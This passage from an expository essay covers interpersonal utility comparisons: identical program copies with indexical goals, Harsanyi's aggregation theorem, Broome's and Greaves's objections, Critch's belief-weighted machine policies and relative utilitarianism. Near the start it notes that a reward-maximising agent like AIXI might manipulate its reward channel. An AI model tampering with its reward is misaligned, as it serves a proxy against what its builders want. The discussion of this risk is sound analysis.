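De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. The AI researcher Abram Demski proposed assigning values to events instead, partly because of difficulties with basing utility on complete states of the world.

An agent could avoid the need for translation if its utility function were about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed, tries to maximise the values in its reward channel. De Blanc was dissatisfied with this approach because the reward is only a proxy for what the agent's builders want, and the agent might manipulate the reward. The approach also wouldn't give two agents a common goal, because each has its own reward channel.

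### Two copies of one program

Even if Ben's numbers for coffee, tea and water were the same as Ana's, they would both reach for the last cup of coffee, because Ana gives 1 to the outcome in which she gets it and Ben gives 1 to the outcome in which he does. Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility*, describes an extreme case in which two copies of one program, whose goal is to gain resources, run in the same environment.

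Suppose ten units of resources are available. If the copies work together they can produce two more and share the total, and if they fight they will destroy six. Each copy's utility is the number of units it ends up with.

| Outcome | Copy A's utility | Copy B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A takes everything | 10 | 0 |
| B takes everything | 0 | 10 |
| They work together | 6 | 6 |
| They fight | 2 | 2 |

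Both copies would describe the best outcome as "I have ten units", but for A that is the first row and for B it is the second. No positive affine transformation can turn one column into the other, because the copies rank those two rows in opposite orders. Skalse defines a utility function as a function from states of the world to numbers, and says an agent optimises it if the agent pushes the world towards states with higher numbers. By this definition, the copies optimise different utility functions.

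The copies have indexical preferences, which are preferences that refer to the agent who has them. One commenter, Robert Miles, pointed out that the program doesn't really contain a utility function, because "I" has no meaning until we say which agent is running the program. We could write what it does contain as a rule f(w, i) that gives the resources of agent i in world w. Setting i to A produces the first column of numbers, and setting i to B produces the second. Another commenter, Vaniver, compared the copies to two clones of Alice, who each want money in their own wallet rather than in the same one.

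Chris van Merwijk replied that the agents don't need any explicit way of referring to themselves. In his example, two identical worms have different utility functions just because they are in different places. The commenter philh thought that the worms would be optimising the same function through different actions. Whether two agents have the same utility function seems to depend on what they bring about. Two identical thermostats have no concept of themselves, but one pushes the bedroom towards 20 °C and the other does the same to the kitchen. Two identical robots that clear litter from opposite shores of a lake also act differently, but they push the world towards the same state, a clean lake.

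If we require an agent's preferences to be about worlds, described without the word "I", we have to decide what to write instead. If we write "copy A" in both programs, the copies have the same utility function, and B works for A. If we write "either copy", they also have the same function, and neither is selfish. If we write each copy's own name in its program, they stay selfish but no longer have the same source code. Each option gives a proper utility function over worlds, but none gives what the original program had.

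In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, describes a case in which an agent would want to drop its indexical preferences. An egoist knows she is about to be copied. Afterwards, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. The egoist now wants that copy to choose the two units, because she expects to become both copies. But the copy will also be an egoist, so it will choose the one unit for itself. She therefore has a reason to change her values before she is copied.

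Her problem would not arise if her utility function had always contained a fixed, detailed description of the person she cares about. Dai doubts that this explains human selfishness, because people aren't born with descriptions of themselves in their brains. A commenter answered that we don't need a description if we have a pointer, such as a number on a computer that marks where in a file some data begins. The same number on a different computer would point to different data, but moving the whole computer doesn't change what the number points to.

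Skalse's copies might also change their values if they could think before learning which copy they were. A commenter called cousin_it suggested that very intelligent copies would adopt the sum of their selfish utilities, each weighted by the prior probability of being that copy. With equal weights, working together scores 6, either copy taking everything scores 5, and fighting scores 2. Both copies would then work together and have the same utility function in the way that Dan and Fay do.

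Skalse replied that any agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate if enforcing cooperation would leave them better off than conflict. The same argument would therefore suggest that very intelligent agents rarely have different utility functions. But cousin_it thought copies were a special case. Identical programs reason identically until they observe something different, so they barely need to bargain. They only need to be updateless, meaning that they follow the policy they would have chosen before their observations. Van Merwijk objected that a program might not know about its copies, or might be unable to rewrite itself without first observing something. Two human sociopaths, for instance, couldn't adopt the average of their utilities without major changes to their brains. cousin_it agreed that the suggestion was mostly about idealised agents.

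The weighted sum also counts one unit of A's utility as equal to one unit of B's. This seems reasonable for the copies because the same rule f produced both columns. A program that doesn't yet know which copy it is can use f to rank being A in one outcome against being B in another. If a rule like f existed for people, we could compare their utilities too.

### One function behind everyone

Harsanyi thought that a single function could give everyone's utility. Let A be the resources available to a person, and let R list all the psychological characteristics that make her utility function different from other people's, including the effects of her genes, education and experience. Her utility is V(A, R), where V represents the laws of psychology. Since R includes every difference between people, V is the same for everyone.

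He admitted that we know very little about V, so we have to estimate it, and our estimates will sometimes be badly wrong, especially for people from very different backgrounds. He also thought that some comparisons might be impossible. If some people claim to get great enjoyment from an esoteric kind of abstract art, someone who sees nothing in it may be unable to tell whether they are deceiving themselves. But he thought a comparison could be mistaken without being meaningless.

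Harsanyi tried to derive V from extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. For example, someone might prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. If everyone had the same extended preferences, including preferences over lotteries, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would give one utility function for every person in every situation. It would have a single unit and a single zero, so we could compare both gains and levels.

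Extended preferences can seem to make no sense. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives the example of Makena, who prefers meat to fish, and Laurence, who prefers fish to meat. Makena might prefer being Makena and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish. But Makena knows she cannot be Laurence. Adler concluded that such a "preference" is really a judgement about who is better off. Greaves and Lederman object that we would then no longer derive comparisons from preferences, which was the purpose of the theory.

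They argue that extended preferences are a kind of indexical preference and no more mysterious than indexical beliefs. The philosopher John Perry described a shopper who knows that someone in the supermarket is spilling sugar, but doesn't realise that it is him. He knows the relevant facts about the shop, but not which person in it he is. Philosophers often represent such beliefs using centred worlds, each of which pairs a possible world with an individual in it. An extended preference ranks centred worlds, as the rule f does for the two copies. Makena can have one while knowing who she is, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay sick.

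Even if extended preferences make sense, they seem to differ between people. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) says he prefers his life as an academic, with an academic's characteristics, to the life of a financial adviser with a financial adviser's characteristics. He expects a financial adviser would have the opposite preference.

Harsanyi argued that such disagreements disappear if we describe the alternatives fully enough. Something caused Broome and the financial adviser to have different preferences, and the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, whom Broome quotes, proposed making that cause part of the object of the preferences. Both would then compare being an academic whose upbringing and experiences make him value academic life with being a financial adviser whose history makes her value advising. Kolm concluded that their preferences must be identical,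 since nothing would be left to explain a difference. In the 1970s Arrow, who had earlier said that interpersonal comparisons had no meaning, similarly proposed counting the ability to enjoy wine as a good, as well as the wine itself.

### Broome's objection

Broome replies that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. To show the mistake, he uses a person whose preferences between comfort, c, and excitement, e, depend on her age, t. They are represented at each age by

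U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Suppose she has 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, whose base-10 logarithms are 2 and 1. U is then 1.25 when she is 25 and 1.5 when she is 50. The formula describes how she ranks comfort and excitement at each age, so the higher value at 50 doesn't mean she prefers being 50. She may not care about her age at all.

We can check this by changing the scale. If we multiply all her utilities at 25 by 4 and all her utilities at 50 by 2, her preferences at each age stay the same, but the numbers become 5 and 3, so she now seems to prefer being 25. Adam's and Eve's numbers had the same problem, with two children instead of two ages. We can rescale each set of preferences separately, so a formula that covers all of them doesn't tell us how to compare one with another.

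Harsanyi makes the same mistake on a larger scale. A single formula, the same for everyone, could describe how each possible upbringing leads to a set of extended preferences. But it would describe many different preference orderings, not one that everyone shares. Broome can imagine having had the financial adviser's upbringing, and he accepts that he would then have valued her way of life. But he compares the two lives using the values he actually has, and adding her upbringing to the description of her life doesn't remove the effects of his own. Broome calls the idea that it does "a fantasy".

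His objection seems decisive if V is only supposed to represent preferences. Greaves and Lederman note that Harsanyi sometimes seems to be writing about felt satisfaction instead. V could then represent how much satisfaction a person with characteristics R gets from resources A, on the same scale for everyone. But Harsanyi would have to measure satisfaction by signs other than preferences, which brings back List's problem of whether the same signs indicate the same amount of satisfaction in everyone.

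Broome considers another argument for shared extended preferences. If he had all of the financial adviser's characteristics, nothing of his own personality would remain. Her life would therefore be exactly as good for him as it is for her, and the same is true for anyone else who imagines being her. So if people prefer whatever would be better for them, they must all have the same extended preferences.

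Broome accepts this argument except for its assumption that people prefer what would be better for them. One defence of the assumption is that a life is better for someone because she prefers it. But then Broome's preference for academic life would make academics better off than financial advisers, and it is hard to see how one man's preference could do that. Another defence is that rational and well-informed people prefer what is in fact better for them. Broome answers that he values contributing to knowledge while the adviser values an opulent lifestyle, and neither need be irrational or badly informed. He thinks some lives are objectively better than others but doubts that every pair can be ranked. Pivato's approximate comparisons allow some pairs to go unranked.

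In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) argues against ordinalism, the view that only preferences can tell us about well-being. He has no doubt that we can compare people's well-being, and since ordinalism rules out such comparisons, he concludes that it is false.

### Could people's extended preferences be combined?

If people have different extended preferences, we might still be able to combine them into one ranking of how well off everyone is. Greaves and Lederman assume for the sake of argument that a reasonable method exists, and ask whether the result would fit the view that people are better off when their preferences are satisfied. On this view, the ranking should follow each person's preferences about her own life and any extended preference that everyone shares.

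These two requirements can conflict. Greaves and Lederman adapt Broome's example to Olga, who prefers to be an academic, and Neil, who prefers to be a banker. Suppose both of them think that Olga has more talent for banking and Neil has more talent for academic work. Each cares about the career first and talent second, so their extended preferences, from best to worst, are:

| Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
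|---|---|
| Being Neil as an academic | Being Olga as a banker |
| Being Olga as an academic | Being Neil as a banker |
| Being Olga as a banker | Being Neil as an academic |
| Being Neil as a banker | Being Olga as an academic |

Olga prefers academic work for herself, so she must be better off as an academic than as a banker. Both of them would rather be Olga as a banker than Neil as a banker, so Olga as a banker must be better off than Neil as a banker. Neil prefers banking for himself, so he must be better off as a banker than as an academic. Both would rather be Neil as an academic than Olga as an academic, so Neil as an academic must be better off than Olga as an academic. But the first three conclusions imply that Olga as an academic is better off than Neil as an academic, which contradicts the fourth, so no ranking can satisfy all four.

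Harsanyi could avoid this by requiring everyone to accept Olga's preferences when they imagine being Olga, and Neil's when they imagine being Neil. Neil would then have to rank being Olga as an academic above being Olga as a banker. But he might think so little of academic work that he would want Olga's tastes to go unsatisfied even if they were his own. Greaves and Lederman find nothing irrational or ill-informed in that preference, at least in the usual sense of those words.

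Suppose instead that rational people must prefer a life whenever it is at least as good as the alternative for the person living it. This would require Neil to accept Olga's preferences about her own life. But if he and Olga could still rationally disagree about whether her life was better than his, neither life could be better, and they couldn't be equally good. With millions of people, someone will disagree about almost any pair of lives. If one rational person thought education made a life worse, we couldn't say that an educated person was better off than an otherwise identical uneducated person.

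A still stronger rule would require rational preferences to match the facts about well-being exactly, so that all rational people agree. Greaves and Lederman accept that this is consistent, but it makes the theory circular. Preferences would be rational because they matched the facts about well-being, and those facts would depend on which preferences were rational. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and that people are rational only if their beliefs about mathematics are true. One person's ideal preferences would also depend on everyone else's, and could change just because another person existed.

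Greaves and Lederman conclude that anyone who thinks well-being is the satisfaction of preferences should look for another way to compare it. One possibility is to compare positions in each person's own ranking, as Hausman's rule does. The other, which they say has received less attention, is to treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people. We seem to assume such facts when we say that a girl wants another scoop of ice cream more than her brother does. Jevons could have accepted that these facts exist and still asked how we could discover them.

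## If a group's choices must be rational, do its members' utilities have to be added up?

People who can't agree on how to compare their utilities may still have to make choices together. In 1955, Harsanyi proved that if a group's choices satisfy the same axioms as a rational individual's, and the group follows its members whenever they all agree, it must choose as if it were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. Adding up utilities was out of favour by then. Harsanyi begins *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* with the economist Abram Bergson's proposal to replace the sum with a social welfare function, which could be any formula that suited one's values. Harsanyi's conditions leave a group much less choice of formula.

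### The theorem and a proof for two people

The theorem has three conditions:

- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too.
- If every member regards lottery L as at least as good as M, so does the group, and if some member also strictly prefers L, so does the group.

The last condition is a form of the Pareto criterion, and I'll call it unanimity here.

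The "group" can be a committee, a voting rule, or one person judging what would be better overall.

If u₁, …, uₙ are the members' VNM utility functions, the theorem guarantees that there are positive weights w₁, …, wₙ for which the group's own VNM utility for any outcome x is, apart from a constant,

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves this for two people with hardly any algebra. The same proof works for Ana and Ben, who both give coffee a utility of 1 and water 0. Tea is worth 0.8 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben. Suppose a group has to rank every way of handing out these drinks. On the group's scale, let coffee for both be 1 and water for both be 0. Let w be the group's utility if Ana gets coffee and Ben gets water, and v its utility if Ben gets coffee and Ana gets water.

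Ana is indifferent between getting tea and getting an 80% chance of coffee, with water otherwise. If Ben gets water either way, he is indifferent too. By unanimity the group must then be indifferent, so tea for Ana and water for Ben is worth 0.8w to it. In the same way, tea for Ben and water for Ana is worth 0.5v.

To find x, the group's utility for giving both of them tea, compare two ways of using a coin:

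- Together: on heads both get tea, and on tails both get water.
- Apart: on heads Ana gets tea and Ben gets water, and on tails the reverse.

Each person has an even chance of tea or water either way, so neither minds which method the group uses, and the group must be indifferent too. The two expected utilities are therefore equal:

½x + ½ × 0 = ½(0.8w) + ½(0.5v)

This gives x = 0.8w + 0.5v, which is Ana's utility times w plus Ben's times v. The same steps work for any other pair of drinks. If Ana and Ben both get coffee, the steps give w + v = 1.

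People who value equality for its own sake may object to the comparison of the two coin tosses. "Together" always leaves Ana and Ben with the same drink, and "apart" never does, so an egalitarian could prefer "together" even though neither Ana nor Ben does. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves mentions this as a principled reason to reject unanimity for gambles. Other critics keep unanimity and deny that a group's preferences have to satisfy independence.

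According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, and later authors gave various new proofs. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that he assumed, without saying so until 1992, that any outcome for one person can occur with any outcome for another. The proof above also assumes this, for example when Ana gets tea while Ben gets water. The theorem is true without this assumption, but the weights may then not be unique. In an extreme case, Dan and Fay care only about their daughter and have the same utility function, so any positive weights give the same ranking.

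Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, which is about rules that must work for every combination of individual utilities. Harsanyi's theorem applies to one set of people with the preferences they actually have, and the weights can differ for another set.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof doesn't determine w and v. They represent the group's own judgements about giving one person coffee and the other water, which the group can make however it likes.

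Suppose again that one cup of coffee and one of tea are left. The group's utility is w + 0.5v if Ana gets the coffee and 0.8w + v if Ben does, so Ana should get it only if w is more than 2.5 times v. A group with weights of 0.5 for each of them gives the coffee to Ben, while a group with weights of 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben gives it to Ana. Both groups satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions.

The weights also depend on the scales we use for Ana's and Ben's utilities. If we multiply Ana's utilities by ten, we must divide her weight by ten to keep the group's preferences the same.

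| Ana's scale | Weights (Ana, Ben) | Ana gets the coffee | Ben gets the coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.05, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.5, 0.5 | 5.25 | 4.5 |

A small weight therefore doesn't mean that the group cares little about someone. We could choose scales on which every weight is 1, so that the group just adds up its members' utilities. Greaves warns against mistaking this for ordinary utilitarianism, which measures everyone's welfare in the same unit. She says Harsanyi has established at most a weighted version.

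One way to remove the weights is to require impartiality, so that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that everyone's utility must then depend on their welfare in the same way, and the group can add utilities on that common scale. This requires us to know when two people have the same level of welfare, and sceptics about comparison deny that we can know this. Other proposals choose the weights by a rescaling or bargaining rule.

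Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem involves comparing people's utilities. Broome thought that it assumes such comparisons are possible, while Jeffrey thought that we could derive them from a group ranking that we judge to be fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with a third view, that the theorem neither assumes comparisons nor lets us derive them, because the group adds up its own valuations of what happens to each person. Harsanyi thought that a moral person acts as if she could compare utilities, just as a rational person facing uncertainty acts as if she gave every hypothesis a probability, even when she has little evidence.

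### Whose trade-off is it?

A sceptic can accept Harsanyi's "as if" and still deny that anyone has compared people's utilities. In an exchange on a rationalist forum, one commenter argued that any formula for combining utilities just expresses the preferences of whoever chose it. The commenter had opinions about which strangers' lives to save, and gave more weight to people who felt closer, but had no access to those people's utilities. The commenter also denied that such a formula could justify overriding somebody's preferences. Unanimous choices didn't seem to provide a comparison either, because we can recognise one by knowing only whether each person gains or loses, not how much.

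A defender of the theorem replied that anyone who accepts both unanimity and the axioms is already making trade-offs. We can see why by supposing that a group tries to avoid them by being indifferent whenever Ana and Ben disagree. Consider three outcomes:

| Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X | Coffee | Tea |
| Y | Tea | Coffee |
| Z | Coffee | Water |

Suppose a group is indifferent between two options whenever its members disagree about which is better. Ana prefers X to Y and Ben prefers Y to X, so the group is indifferent between X and Y. Ana also prefers Z to Y and Ben prefers Y to Z, so the group is indifferent between Y and Z. By transitivity, it must be indifferent between X and Z. But Ana gets coffee in both X and Z, while Ben gets tea in X and water in Z and prefers tea, so unanimity requires the group to prefer X to Z. The group therefore has to take a side in at least one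 of the disagreements.

The group could instead leave X and Y unranked, but this would violate completeness. Sen's method of using a range of exchange rates leaves options unranked whenever the rates give different rankings. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes economists' work on groups whose members have incomplete preferences themselves. A group without complete preferences can still add up its members' values. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) proves versions of Harsanyi's theorem in which the group's values are still a linear function of the members' values, although these values may no longer be single numbers.

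The defender was right that a group can't satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions without trading one person's utility against another's. But this doesn't make any particular rate of exchange correct, and the defender agreed that each altruist could have different weights. Robbins's Brahmin could accept every condition and still count his own happiness ten times as much as an untouchable's. The commenter had thought the defender wanted everyone to use the same formula, and the disagreement mostly disappeared once that misunderstanding was cleared up.

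The commenter also rejected unanimity as a goal. The VNM axioms allow Ana not to care whether Ben gets tea or water, even if he prefers tea and she would lose nothing if he got it. The theorem applies to people who already want others' preferences satisfied, at least when nobody loses by it.

### Is a sum of utilities a sum of welfare?

Even if a group has settled on its weights, it may not be adding up what utilitarians care about. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's theorem concerns VNM utility, while utilitarianism concerns welfare. A person's VNM utility and welfare may rank outcomes in the same order but differ in how much better one outcome is than another.

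Suppose that two people's welfare is the square root of their VNM utility, that we can compare their welfare, and that the group gives them equal weight. The group has to choose between an unequal outcome and an equal one.

| Outcome | Utilities | Total utility | Welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 100, 0 | 100 | 10, 0 | 10 |
| Equal | 36, 36 | 72 | 6, 6 | 12 |

Harsanyi's sum favours the unequal outcome, while a utilitarian who adds up welfare favours the equal one.

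These people like to take risks with their welfare. Each prefers an even chance of 10 or 0 to a certain 6, because the gamble has an expected utility of 50 and the certain 6 has a utility of 36. Both would therefore rather toss a coin for the 10 than have 6 each. A group that maximised total welfare would refuse the toss, because it would lower the total from 12 to 10, and so the group would overrule a unanimous preference. If welfare and utility differ in this way, Harsanyi's conditions count against utilitarianism.

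Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the opposite case, in which utility is the square root of welfare and people are cautious about risk. Giving two people 5 units of welfare each produces the same total welfare as giving one person 10 and the other none. But total utility is about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one, so the group prefers the equal outcome. The result is prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's objection but think the theorem is still important, because it connects how a group should treat inequality with how its members should treat risk.

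Given this connection, if the group is also impartial, everyone's utility must depend on welfare in the same way, so everyone must have the same attitude to risks with their own welfare. If Carla is more cautious about such risks than Ana, no group that includes them both can satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and be impartial. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this requirement incredible, but suggest that it gives some support to utilitarianism, since being neutral about risk seems the least arbitrary attitude for everyone to share.

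Sen objected that there was "no obligation" to mean VNM utility when talking about welfare. Harsanyi never answered this directly, but replied that using VNM utilities to evaluate every policy while refusing to call them welfare would be an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

Greaves thinks Harsanyi had a better defence available. She imagines people storing cubic packages, one of whom asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone can tell which packages are bigger, but the question has no answer until they decide whether "twice as big" refers to the sides, the faces or the volume. She suggests that "well-being" was similarly imprecise before decision theory. Utilitarians could say which of two lives was better for someone, but their use of the word didn't determine exactly how much better. That would have left Harsanyi free to make it more precise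 by adopting the VNM scale. On this view, no further fact settles whether the people in the example really have 10 units of welfare or 100.

Greaves prefers the VNM scale to a physical one, such as a hormone level, because the VNM scale comes from judgements about which gambles are better for a person. It must therefore reflect how much the differences between outcomes matter, which a hormone level might not. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) had tried to answer Sen differently, by adding axioms that connect VNM utility with a separate measure of welfare. Greaves objects that this assumes we already have such a measure.

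Her conclusion is tentative, and there may be more to Sen's question than she allows. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a way to measure welfare without gambles, by asking which changes improve a life more. Carla could say that getting tea instead of water improves her life as much as getting coffee instead of tea. If her answers to many such questions are consistent, they put tea at 0.5, while her gambles put it at 0.8. Greaves could say that both scales are acceptable ways of making "well-being" precise. That would mean Harsanyi hasn't changed the subject, but it wouldn't give someone who trusts Carla's answers a reason to use his scale.

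### When members have different beliefs

Ana and Ben have so far agreed on how likely each outcome is. According to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), Harsanyi's theorem implicitly assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and it fails if people use their own.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance, but they agree about the odds on a roulette wheel. Ana is indifferent between getting coffee if it rains and getting coffee if she wins a roulette bet with a 90% chance of winning, with water otherwise. If Ben gets water whatever happens, he is indifferent too. By unanimity, the group must also be indifferent, so if it gives Ana any weight, it must put the chance of rain at 90%. The same argument with Ben's coffee puts the chance at 10%. The group can't use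 both probabilities, so it has to give either Ana or Ben no weight. But that violates unanimity, which requires the group to care about each person's gains when nobody else loses.

In 1995 the economist Philippe Mongin proved a more general result for agents who satisfy Savage's axioms. If the members' beliefs and utilities are different enough, the group cannot satisfy those axioms and respect unanimity without adopting one member's preferences as its own.

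Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont concluded that unanimity is too strong a requirement. As Greaves reports, they thought people have authority over their own tastes, but their beliefs about facts deserve less deference. Two people may both want to bet on the weather just because each thinks the other is wrong, and that seems a poor reason for the group to approve of the bet. A government could get its probabilities from meteorologists and still add up its citizens' utilities. This is harder if the members are deciding whether to form a group, because they may refuse to join unless they expect to benefit by their own estimates.

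Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied a case of this kind. Two parties, such as two countries or a couple buying a household robot, want to build a machine that will act for both of them. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They look for a Pareto optimal policy, one that they can't change to benefit one party without making it worse for the other, where each party judges by its own beliefs. Such a policy maximises

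w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

where E₁ is an average using the first party's probabilities and E₂ an average using the second's.

Critch shows that the best policy for this sum is also the best policy for a single imaginary agent that is unsure which party's picture of the world is correct. This agent starts by giving the parties probabilities w₁ and w₂ of being right, and wants to satisfy whichever party is right. As it observes the world, it becomes more confident in the party that predicted its observations better. The machine therefore has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to the machine's observations.

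Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights. Tomorrow the machine will check the weather before handing out the last coffee and the last tea. If it rains, the machine multiplies Ana's weight by 0.9 and Ben's by 0.1. Her weight is then nine times his, which is more than the 2.5 times she needs to get the coffee. If it stays dry, Ben gets the coffee.

| Policy | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
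|---|---|---|
| Let the weather decide | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Both of them prefer to let the weather decide, because each expects to win. A machine with fixed weights would have no reason to do this, because it would give the coffee to the same person in wet or dry weather, unless the weights happened to make the two outcomes equally good.

The policy works like a bet between Ana and Ben, and the loser's influence over the machine can shrink a great deal. If each repeated their forecast for three days and it rained every day, Ana's weight would be 729 times Ben's. Someone who assigned zero probability to what happened would lose all influence. Ben might then want to rebuild the machine, even though he thought the policy was good when he agreed to it.

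If Ana and Ben had the same beliefs, every observation would multiply both weights by the same number, so their ratio would never change. Harsanyi's fixed weights are therefore a special case of Critch's result. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version of the work, also notes this. In both theorems, the parties still have to agree on their starting weights.

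## Can a rescaling or bargaining rule stand in for a comparison?

Harsanyi's theorem leaves a group free to choose its members' weights, and people who can't compare their utilities have no obvious way to choose them. They could agree on a rule that uses only each person's preferences, so nobody has to judge who gains more. Some of these rules rescale everyone's utilities before adding them up, and others treat the choice as a bargain.

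Suppose Ann and Ben have to spend a week's holiday together and have four options:

| Option | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: an opera festival | 1 | 0 |
| B: hiking by a lake | 0.05 | 1 |
| C: hiking away from the lake | 0 | 1 |
| D: staying at home | 0 | 0 |

Ann wants to hear the opera and cares about little else, though she would slightly enjoy seeing the lake. Ben wants to hike, doesn't care about the lake, and likes the opera and staying at home equally. If they can't agree, they will stay at home. They can also let a lottery decide, such as a coin toss between the opera and the hike.

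### Scales that run from 0 to 1

Range normalisation is the rule from Hausman's argument, with 1 for each person's best option and 0 for the worst. The rescaled utility of option x is

(u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u)

Ann's and Ben's numbers already have this form, so we can add them. A scores 1, B 1.05, C 1 and D 0, so the rule picks B. If Ann multiplied all her utilities by ten, the formula would divide them by ten again, so nobody can outweigh the others just by reporting enormous utilities. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives this as one reason for using such a rule.

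Adding up these rescaled utilities is known as relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Arrow had required a group to rank two options using only its members' preferences between those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly drop the part of this condition that stops the group from considering how strongly its members feel. We can measure the strength of a preference only by bringing in other options. For example, Ann prefers A to B, but we need her preferences among gambles involving D to learn that the gap between A and B is 19 times the gap between B and D.

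Adding an option that neither person prefers to any other can also distort the result. Suppose a friend offers Ann and Ben a flat full of cats. Ann thinks it would be as good as home, so its utility is 0 for her. Ben is allergic, and the flat is as far below home for him as hiking is above it, so its utility is −1 for him. Ben's scale now starts at the flat, which raises A and D to 0.5 for him and leaves B and C at 1. A scores 1.5 and B still scores 1.05, so adding the flat makes them go to the opera. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow noticed in 1951 that adding or removing such options can affect the result.

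A wish that nobody can grant has a similar effect. Suppose Ben wants the number of stars in the galaxy to be odd far more than he wants any holiday. If that is worth 1 to him, hiking might be worth only 0.1, although he still chooses between holidays as before. A now scores 1 and B scores 0.15. The wish has reduced Ben's influence over the holiday by nine tenths. We could avoid this by fixing everyone's scale with a set of familiar outcomes, but somebody would have to choose the set and decide that it matters equally to everyone.

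Rescaling over only the available options also excludes exotic wishes. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives two versions of relative utilitarianism from axioms, one using the options on the menu and the other using every option possible in the setting. It also repeats an example that makes the menu version look bad. Under option X, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth child dies of an illness. Under option Y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth child is cured. If the scale includes only X and Y, each of the four gives X a 1 and Y a 0, and the fifth child does the reverse, so X wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes possible outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to each child's score, and Y wins.

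When there are only two options, rescaling by the menu amounts to counting votes, because anyone who prefers one option gives it 1 and the other 0, however much they care. Majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks three options X ≻ Y ≻ Z, another Y ≻ Z ≻ X, and a third Z ≻ X ≻ Y. Two of the three prefer Z to X, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer X to Y. A group that rescales for each pair separately would switch from X to Z, then to Y, then back to X.

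In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show that every statistical rule of this kind can produce such cycles if it rescales separately for each decision. They focus mainly on people who are unsure which moral theory is true and want to give each theory some influence. Comparing theories raises the same problem as comparing Ann and Ben, since each theory has its own scale.

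Rescaling for each decision can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal gives two people a gain of 1 and the third a loss of 3, with a different loser each time. Every proposal passes by two votes to one, and everyone ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson similarly argues that several methods that avoid comparing moral theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite choices.

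A scale that covers every possible option stays the same from one decision to the next, so it avoids the cycles and the three bad votes. But the exotic wishes then affect the scale again. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* recommends the menu version for bargaining, where people can ignore options that somebody would never accept, and the wider version for public policy. It advises against creating other versions for particular cases, because a planner who could choose the context each time could justify almost any decision.

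The wider version can conflict with the usual methods of policy analysis. In one of the paper's examples, a firm charges students $20 and adults $35 for a product that costs nothing to make. If the law required a single price, the firm would charge $30. Economists often judge such a law by consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay beyond what they paid.

| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total surplus | Rescaled total |
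|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| One price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.06 + 0.33 = 0.39 |

The rescaled figures are each group's surplus divided by what it would be if the product were free, which is $40,000 for students and $245,000 for adults. A single price gives a larger total surplus, but two prices are better under relative utilitarianism if there are as many students as adults. The single price would take away most of the students' surplus without compensating them.

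All these calculations assume that people report their preferences honestly. Range normalisation stops Ann from exaggerating the size of her utilities, but not from lying about the gaps between them. If she claims not to care about the lake, she reports 1, 0, 0, 0, so A, B and C tie at 1. If they then draw lots, her true expected utility is (1 + 0.05 + 0)/3 = 0.35, instead of the 0.05 she would get by being honest.

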